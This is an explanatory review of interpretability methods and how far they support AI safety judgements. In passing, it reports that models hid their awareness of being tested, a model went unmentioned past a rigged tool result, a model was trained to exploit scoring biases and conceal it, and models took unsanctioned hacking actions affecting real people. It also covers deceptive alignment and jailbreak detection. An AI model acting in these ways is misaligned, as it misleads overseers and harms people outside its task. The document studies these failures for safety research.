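Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these explain only a small part of what the model does.

Much of the missing computation is in the error terms. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on a typical token. Its reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent, compared with about 11.5 per cent for the 18-layer model. These errors affect a graph at every step, so their total influence can be larger than these percentages. In one example graph for the 18-layer model, 61 per cent of the influence on the output came from the prompt tokens and 39 per cent from error terms.

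Some graphs consist almost entirely of error terms. When someone asked for malware in text with scrambled spelling and capitals, the model refused, but almost every node for the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal. Requests like this are the ones safety researchers most want to understand, but they are unlike the text the transcoder was trained on.

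The graphs also don't explain attention, because they take the attention weights as given. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph for "Sally" shows that the name appeared earlier, but not that an induction head found it by matching "Aunt". Similarly, when the model answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that it copied the letter of the correct option, 1945, but not how it identified that option as correct.

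Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well the graphs predict the results of experiments. They ranked pairs of features by their influence on each other in the graph and compared this ranking with the effects of switching off one feature in each pair in the original model. The correlation between the rankings was 0.72, where 1 is perfect. After an intervention, the corrected copy and the original still changed in similar ways one layer later, but they diverged greatly over many layers. The graphs are therefore a good source of hypotheses but are less reliable for long chains of steps.

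### Features in networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether the features that sparse autoencoders find in a model come from its training. They trained autoencoders on Pythia, a public family of models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model then described 100 features from each autoencoder and tried to tell from each description which marked words activated the feature.

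In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models, especially when the models were larger. The random copies can't do anything useful with language, so a high score doesn't show that an autoencoder has found something the model learned. The scores fell close to chance only when the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

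Text contains sparse features, since most words are absent from most sentences, and a random network preserves some of this structure. Heap and colleagues illustrated this by squeezing three sparse features into two dimensions and passing them through a random network, after which the three directions were still visible. A feature that responds to "cat" in a random network is therefore real, but it comes from the text. They don't conclude that the features of trained models are meaningless, and they found a difference that the usual scores don't capture. In the random copies, features responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas in the trained models they became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

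Korznikov and colleagues studied the same problem using synthetic data, for which they knew the true features. They combined 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, about 20 at a time, with some features much more common than others. Four kinds of autoencoder reproduced the data fairly well, each explaining about 71 per cent of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, almost all of them common, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce activations well and still miss most of the features behind them.

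They then compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which part of the network stayed random or close to it. On activations from real language models, these nearly matched the ordinary ones:

| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How well descriptions fit the features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
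| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

One of these versions is only partly random, because training could move each feature's direction until its similarity to the random starting direction fell to 0.8. A direction that has moved that far can have a similarity of 0.6 with a true feature at right angles to the start, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only 0.02. This version could therefore learn a good deal. The comparison is stronger evidence against the tests than against autoencoders, and Korznikov and colleagues also conclude that the tests aren't enough to show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

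### Several answers for one network

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations and varied only the random starting weights. For a feed-forward network in Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with about 131,000 features each shared only 30 per cent of them. If the model had one true set of features, the autoencoders ought to have found it. Paulo and Belrose advise researchers to treat an autoencoder's features as a useful way of dividing up the activations, not as a complete list of the features the model really uses.

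Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the disagreement matters less than the 30 per cent figure suggests. The features that recur across training runs contribute most to reconstructing activations and preserving the model's predictions. The others have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare, superficial patterns in the text. Even these often reflect something stable, because different sets of directions can describe the same space. For example, suppose activations are spread evenly over a plane. One dictionary might describe them with directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with directions at 60, 180 and 300. The two dictionaries share no directions but describe the plane equally well.

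This reply is reassuring for someone who wants to know what information a model holds. But if another training run would have divided the same plane differently, it is less helpful to someone reading an attribution graph that names a particular feature as a step in a computation.

Explanations of whole computations can differ in the same way. Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained networks on Boolean functions, keeping them small enough to examine every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. When they started from candidate algorithms instead, more than one matched the network's activations under the usual causal tests.

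Méloux and colleagues suggest that having competing accounts of a network may be acceptable if people want only to predict or change its behaviour, because accounts that do this equally well are equally useful. Finding the network's actual algorithm requires stricter tests. Bushnaq and colleagues attempt one by requiring a circuit to keep working while other parts are partly switched on. It isn't clear how often competing accounts fit equally well in large models, where nobody can list all the alternatives.

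### A comparison with simple probes

Korznikov and colleagues mention several studies in which autoencoders did badly on practical tasks. In the best known, from March 2025, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained several kinds of classifier to detect harmful requests and tested them on types of jailbreak that were not in the training data. Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect. A classifier that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. One with about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the probes on the new jailbreaks. Linear probes also did worse when they received the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activation, which suggests the autoencoder had lost relevant information.

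The team then gave autoencoders a lower priority, some months before announcing its wider turn away from full reverse-engineering. But its test favoured probes, because the researchers already knew what they wanted to detect and had labelled examples of it. Autoencoders may be more useful to someone who doesn't yet know what to look for. Anthropic has continued to work on them, and its June *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes a new version that averages activations over a whole turn of a conversation.

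### Putting activations into words

In 2026 much of the attention moved to methods that describe activations in ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the method that Anthropic has used on its leading models. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser, receives an activation $h$ in place of a word and writes a short text $z$ about it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the text and has to reproduce the activation. Training reduces

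$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2, \qquad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(h),$$

where AV is the verbaliser and AR the reconstructor. The idea is that a text from which the activation can be rebuilt must contain most of the information in it.

This formula doesn't require the text to be readable, so the two models could develop a private code, and in some early experiments the text did turn into gibberish. The researchers now begin by training both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and they penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far from ordinary language. To check for a hidden code, they paraphrased the texts, translated them into French and shuffled their order, which made the reconstructions only slightly worse.

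The texts explain 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the activations after the training on summaries, and 60 to 80 per cent by the end of training. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) cites as an advantage of the method that this measure of fidelity can be compared across models. But the autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues tested on synthetic data also explained about 71 per cent of the variance, and most of them missed over 90 per cent of the features. A high share of explained variance is therefore weak evidence that the texts are correct.

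Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the verbalisers' words directly, on questions with known answers. Performance improved during training for all three Claude models studied, though sometimes only a little. On one classification test, the verbaliser for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 per cent.

The verbaliser's individual statements are often false. For example, it might report that a text mentions a particular Korean king when the text is only about Korean historical records. More training didn't reduce the rate of false statements about the text. General themes are more reliable than details, and statements are more reliable when they recur across neighbouring tokens. Researchers can check a claim about the text by reading it, but they have no such check for a claim about the model's internal reasoning.

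### Use on leading models

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the method to investigate why an early version of the model sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions of its activations repeatedly referred to Russian well before the answer began, in a way that suggested the model represented the user as a non-native English speaker. These descriptions led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

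In another case, researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. The two methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone.

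The researchers can also edit a description and turn it back into an activation. They repeated the rhyme experiment on Opus 4.6, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" and "carrot" with "cheese" in the description at the line break. When they pushed the activation in the corresponding direction, the model ended the line with "mouse" or "house" only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

The method can detect things a model doesn't write down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used it to look for signs that Opus 4.6 regarded a task as a test. They flagged a transcript if the description of any of 50 randomly chosen tokens mentioned this suspicion. They flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts in 10 of 16 sets of tests, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned the suspicion in its output. They also flagged two of 50 ordinary programming sessions, both of them conversations about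 designing tests. The figures are useful mainly for comparisons, since in a test about blackmail the model wrote about its suspicion more often than the method detected it.

Anthropic also tried the method on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to exploit known biases in its scoring system and to hide that it was doing so. AI agents with access to the descriptions could identify the cause of this behaviour without seeing the training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help the agents identify it.

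Several groups have extended the approach. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes a single verbaliser that works on several families of models through small adapters. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) applies the idea to the features of sparse autoencoders, and *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies it to the difference between two activations. A related method, the activation oracle, answers questions about an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording the question could shift their own oracles' scores by 10 per cent.

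A weakness of all these methods is that the verbaliser is itself a capable language model and can add information of its own. If it receives an activation that encodes only Dallas, it might mention Texas because it has learned that Dallas is in Texas, even if the model under study never made that step. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports explanations that drew on the verbaliser's processing rather than the studied model's. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also acknowledge that their method reveals what an activation contains at one point, but not the algorithm that produced it. An attribution graph at least shows which connections led to a feature.

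It also requires a lot of computation. For Gemma 3 27B, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so the researchers consider it impractical to cover every token of a text longer than about ten thousand tokens.

### From one prompt to a whole model

An attribution graph describes one run on one prompt. To explain the model in general, researchers would need to know how its features interact on every input. They can get part of this from the transcoder's weights, by multiplying what one feature adds to the residual stream by what a later feature reads from it. The result is a connection strength that doesn't depend on the prompt.

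Because millions of features share one stream, nearly all of them are connected in this sense, including pairs that are never active on the same text. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. They tried to filter it out by giving more weight to pairs that are often active together. This made many connections easier to interpret, but it can hide cases where one feature matters because it suppresses another. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which familiar names suppress. To explain why the model makes up an answer, researchers need to know why those features were inactive.

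The approach worked best for addition, where the researchers could restrict it to features that are active on sums, and most of the remaining connections made sense. Elsewhere they found the general connections hard to understand. In March 2025 Anthropic wrote in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do". Researchers have since explained more behaviours and examined newer models, but as of December 2026 nobody has published a full account of any large language model.

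Researchers have partial accounts of particular behaviours, some of which have passed demanding experimental tests. The account of addition is among the most complete, because there are only 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100 and the researchers who studied it could check how each feature responds to all of them. They found that they had mislabelled several features when they relied on example texts. For instance, they had taken the feature for 6 plus 9 to be one for any sum ending in 5. They expect such mistakes to be more common for behaviours like refusal, where a model may have dozens of similar features and nobody can list all the inputs.

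## How much confidence about behaviour does internal knowledge give?

Someone about to rely on a model might want to know how it usually behaves, how often it does something rare and harmful, or whether any input could make it do so. Each question needs different evidence. Testing is a good way to learn how a model usually behaves, and it doesn't require looking inside the model. If a model gets 100 of 1,000 randomly chosen requests wrong, its error rate on requests of that kind is very probably between 8 and 12 per cent.

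### Failures that tests miss

Rare failures are much harder to test for. If a failure occurs with probability $r$ on each run, the chance that $N$ runs will all miss it is

$$(1-r)^N \approx e^{-rN}.$$

A failure that happens once in a billion runs has a 99.9 per cent chance of not appearing in a million tests. It would take about three billion tests to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. If $N$ tests produce no failures, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below roughly $3/N$. After a million clean tests, the true rate could still be nearly three in a million, which would mean almost 3,000 failures a day at a billion requests a day. Angell, Singhal and colleagues point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that when people query models billions of times a day, even rare worst-case behaviour will occur.

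Rare failures can occur on ordinary inputs. Because the program picks tokens at random, the same request might get a harmless reply 9,999 times and a harmful one the next time. Angell and colleagues criticise current safety evaluations because they test which inputs lead to harm but don't account for this randomness.

A failure rate also holds only for a particular mix of inputs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through about 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems. The search found four incidents that the company already knew about and no others as severe, a rate of about one per 120 million transcripts. All four happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same partner, where the models had internet access by mistake. In a separate test, for which the UK AI Security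 Institute had enabled internet access on purpose, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The models and circumstances differed, but the contrast shows that an average over all of a company's records reveals little about the failure rate in one setting.

### Proofs that cover every input in a range

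A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. Verification software receives a network, a range of inputs and a condition on the output. It then tries either to prove that the condition always holds or to find an input that breaks it. A common approach is to calculate how large or small each intermediate number can become. Take the small network

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

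for $x$ between −1 and 1. Its output is the size of $x$ without the sign, so it never exceeds 1. But each ReLU can reach 1 by itself, so adding their limits proves only that the output is at most 2. This calculation ignores the fact that the two can't both be large at once.

The software can fix this by splitting the range at zero. The second term is 0 when $x$ is positive and the first term is 0 when $x$ is negative, so the output is at most 1 in both cases. With $n$ ReLUs, however, there are up to $2^n$ cases. Good software avoids checking most of them on many networks, but no method can be fast on every network unless P equals NP, because ReLUs can encode any logical formula.

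Researchers compare their verification software in an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues still call the verification of neural networks an open problem in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). A program loses 150 points for an incorrect answer and earns 10 for a correct one. If two programs disagree about whether a condition holds, the organisers accept that it fails only if one of them produces an input that breaks it. They can easily check that input by running the network, whereas a proof that no such input exists takes longer to confirm.

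The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The software had to determine whether changing certain pixels, in some cases only one, could change the label. The problems meant to encourage work on transformers used two much smaller image classifiers, with roughly 70,000 parameters each. Their designers had cut the number of layers and attention heads and replaced layer normalisation. A network that classified sentences had about 4,000 parameters. Researchers tried to verify networks of these sizes, but the software doesn't solve every problem. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 37 million times as many parameters as the larger of the two transformer image classifiers.

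Many of these proofs are also local. A proof that small changes to one photograph can't alter the label a classifier gives it doesn't apply to other photographs. For a language model, it isn't clear what counts as a small change, since replacing one word can reverse the meaning of a request.

### Shorter proofs from a better explanation

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) investigated whether understanding a model's learned algorithm makes it easier to prove something about its behaviour on all inputs. They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to find the largest number in a list of $K$ numbers. In the main experiment, $K$ was 4 and the numbers ran from 0 to 63, so there were 16,777,216 possible lists. Each model had a single attention head and no feed-forward network. On average, the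 models were right 99.92 per cent of the time.

Gross and colleagues worked out the algorithm from one model's weights and then confirmed it in the others. The head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.44. For the list 20, 20, 20, 21, the number 21 therefore gets a weight of

$$\frac{3.44}{3.44 + 1 + 1 + 1} \approx 0.53,$$

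and narrowly beats three copies of its closest rival. Copying is less reliable for numbers below about 7, but only about 0.01 per cent of lists contain nothing larger.

Each proof has two parts. One is a calculation $C$ that turns the weights $\theta$ into a number. The other is a general argument that this number can't exceed the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are:

$$C(\theta) \le \text{accuracy}(\theta) \quad \text{for every } \theta.$$

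The general argument is short, so Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. They devised 102 strategies, including these:

| Strategy | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every list | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the way attention depends on a number's size | 2 million | 70.2% |
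| The same, without a correction for shared inputs | 2 million | 34.9% |

The exhaustive proof requires no understanding of the model, but each additional number in the list makes it at least 64 times longer. The proof in the second row relies on attention producing a weighted average. For example, if the model is right about every list that contains 30, ends in 20 and includes at most one of 5 and 12, it must also be right about the list 5, 12, 30, 20, which includes both. This makes the proof about four million times shorter but lowers the accuracy it guarantees by a few percentage points.

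The still shorter proofs don't check every combination of three numbers, so they have to treat some parts of the model separately. The proof in the last row uses the worst value of each of two parts, even if those values occur on different inputs, as the rough calculation did with the two ReLUs. Correcting for the fact that both parts share an input doubles the guaranteed accuracy. Some of the other short proofs guaranteed almost nothing.

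Gross and colleagues also counted how many numbers someone would still have to look up to describe the model fully if a proof's assumptions were correct. The exhaustive proof leaves about a billion, the one in the second row about 16,000, and the shorter ones between about 4,000 and 8,000. Shorter proofs therefore tended to use more understanding of the model. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was usually better for models that matched the explanation more closely. This is good evidence that the explanation describes what the models actually compute, because a plausible but wrong explanation would have given weak guarantees.

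Even so, the proof guarantees only average accuracy. A guarantee of 95.3 per cent allows nearly 790,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million lists. The proof covers every list but doesn't identify which answers might be wrong, so it gives no confidence about the answer for any particular list. The method also needs an exact definition of success, such as giving the largest number in the list, and nobody has written one for "a reply that does no harm".

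### Why small errors add up

Small unexplained parts of a model may do little harm when it runs but still make a proof about its behaviour useless. Suppose a calculation contains 10,000 unexplained errors, each of size 0.001. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel and the total is typically about 0.1. But if we don't know the signs, a proof must allow for a total of 10. More layers make the problem worse. If an error could at worst double in each layer, a proof about a 96-layer model would have to allow for it to grow by a factor of about $8 \times 10^{28}$, even if it never grew in practice.

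Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even with a one-layer model. In the matrix that determines which numbers get attention, the pattern favouring larger numbers was about 620 times as strong as the next strongest, so they could have ignored the rest with little loss. But this matrix is a product of several others. When they simplified each of those separately and assumed that the leftover errors combined as badly as possible, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude above the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. Multiplying the matrices together first avoids this but makes the proof longer.

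They suspect there is often no short explanation of why errors like these don't build up in real networks. If so, better interpretability tools may not solve the problem, because there would be no hidden pattern to find. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with well-founded estimates, which ARC also aims to produce with its mechanistic estimates.

Gross and colleagues tested 604 more models with other values of $K$, but these had the same simple architecture. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites two later papers on compact proofs and presents the method as a way to grade explanations researchers have reached by other means. A more accurate explanation should allow a tighter guarantee, and a simpler one should allow a shorter proof. The method can be used this way even if the guarantee is too weak to rely on.

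### Estimating what no test has shown

An estimate of how often a rare failure occurs would be useful even without a proof. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) compares ways to make such estimates for small transformers, where the rare event is a particular token getting the highest score on inputs drawn from a precisely defined distribution.

One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that cause the rare output and then corrects for having searched. If $p(x)$ is the normal probability of an input and $q(x)$ its probability in the search, then

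$$P(\text{failure}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{failure}}(x)\right],$$

where the last term is 1 if the input causes a failure and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the search makes every failing input a million times as common as usual. A failure that normally happens once in a billion runs then happens once in a thousand, and each one counts as a millionth of a failure. A million runs would give about 1,000 failures, which is plenty for an estimate. But if the search never reaches some kind of failure, the estimate leaves it out.

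The other approach, activation extrapolation, fits a probability distribution to the model's scores and uses it to estimate how often the model would fail, even if no failure has been observed. Suppose the score of a forbidden token is on average six standard deviations below the highest score among the other tokens, and the gap follows a bell curve. The forbidden token would then have the highest score about once in a billion runs, and a few thousand runs would be enough to measure the average and the spread. The weakness is that the estimate depends on the far end of the curve, which nobody has observed. If the spread were 20 per cent larger than measured, the failure would be almost 300 times as common.

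Both approaches beat ordinary random testing in Wu and Hilton's experiments, and importance sampling, which searches for failures, outperformed the method that extrapolates from the model's scores. Wu and Hilton conclude that stronger guarantees about worst-case performance will require new methods. Their experiments also looked at only a single token from a small model, which is far simpler than a harmful plan that an agent carries out over thousands of steps.

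*Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives deceptive alignment as one reason for this research. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training and testing because it expects to pursue other aims later. Such a model might never fail in a test, so ARC would like to estimate the probability of failure from its weights.

Suppose researchers find that a model leaks passwords only when two features are active at once, and that each is active on one input in 30,000. A million tests would activate each feature about 33 times. If the features are independent, those tests would probably never activate both at once, and the leak should happen about once in 900 million inputs. But if the second feature is active in a tenth of the cases where the first one is, the leak happens once in 300,000 inputs, or 3,000 times as often. Researchers who know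 the mechanism can therefore estimate how often the model will leak without observing a leak, but a wrong assumption about how the parts interact can make the estimate useless.

Winer warns that checking a model one neuron at a time would miss any deception that depends on how neurons interact, since no single neuron can be deceptive. He wants to divide a model into parts that are simple and can't combine to cause harm. He also cautions against assuming that two neurons are correlated in general just because they were correlated in 100 samples.

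If such estimates became reliable, developers could train a model to make the estimated chance of catastrophe as small as possible. Training would also exploit any flaw in the estimate, so the method would have to stay reliable during training. Winer lists two further requirements that have little to do with reading weights: a usable description of the inputs that people really send, and a mathematical definition of which outputs are good. ARC's recent successes are still a long way from this. Hilton and colleagues beat random sampling by a logarithmic factor in cases that include random logical formulas and sequences of linear operations, but not trained language models.

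Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model can also contain certain planted behaviours that no efficient inspection will detect.

### What safety judgements rest on in 2026

Developers judge the safety of leading models mostly by means other than examining their internals. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed sets of tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which people or AI systems search for misbehaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case about misaligned models on eight claims, none of which is that researchers have read a model's learned algorithm and found it safe. The first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing.

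Anthropic claims that severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour in general, and that the company doesn't know about, is "very unlikely". It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, an examination of how it trained the current models, and an alignment assessment. Anthropic says each of these shows only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify a stronger conclusion, but only if they wouldn't all be wrong for the same reason. For example, if Anthropic's methods can't detect some kind of misalignment, its good experience with earlier models is weak evidence that those models were free of it.

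Interpretability contributes mainly by checking whether behavioural tests can be trusted. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic used it for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge then scored how far the model had treated the situation as a test. The judge found that treating it as a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. A test that records only outputs would miss many such cases, since a model may suspect it is being tested without writing that down.

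This finding reduces confidence in the tests without providing a substitute for them. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about how, or how much, the suspicion changed the model's behaviour. A model might behave better because it expects people to examine its actions, or worse because it believes nothing it does is real. The models in the four cybersecurity incidents had been told they were in a simulation, but this doesn't show that they would have acted differently otherwise. Researchers could learn more by suppressing the activations associated with the suspicion and repeating the test, as they have done with planned rhymes.

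Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after cybersecurity incidents involving the company's models. Interpretability has helped explain bad behaviour after people noticed it. For example, it led researchers to the training examples that made Claude Opus 4.6 answer in Russian. This helps repair a model, but explaining a known failure is easier than finding one nobody has seen.

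Outside assessors have also relied largely on evidence about behaviour and capabilities. To assess whether Mythos 5.1 could speed up AI research, METR (2026) used 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee, along with a few tests of its own. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the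 review, but made no redactions.

An argument from limited capabilities requires much less knowledge of a model than an argument from good aims. If a model can't carry out a catastrophic plan, nobody has to show that it would never try. Abilities also tend to show up in ordinary performance, which tests measure well unless the model deliberately underperforms. Relying on a model's aims requires confidence about how it would behave in rare situations, including ones that no test has reproduced. But the argument from capabilities weakens as models become more capable, and Anthropic warns in its report that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.
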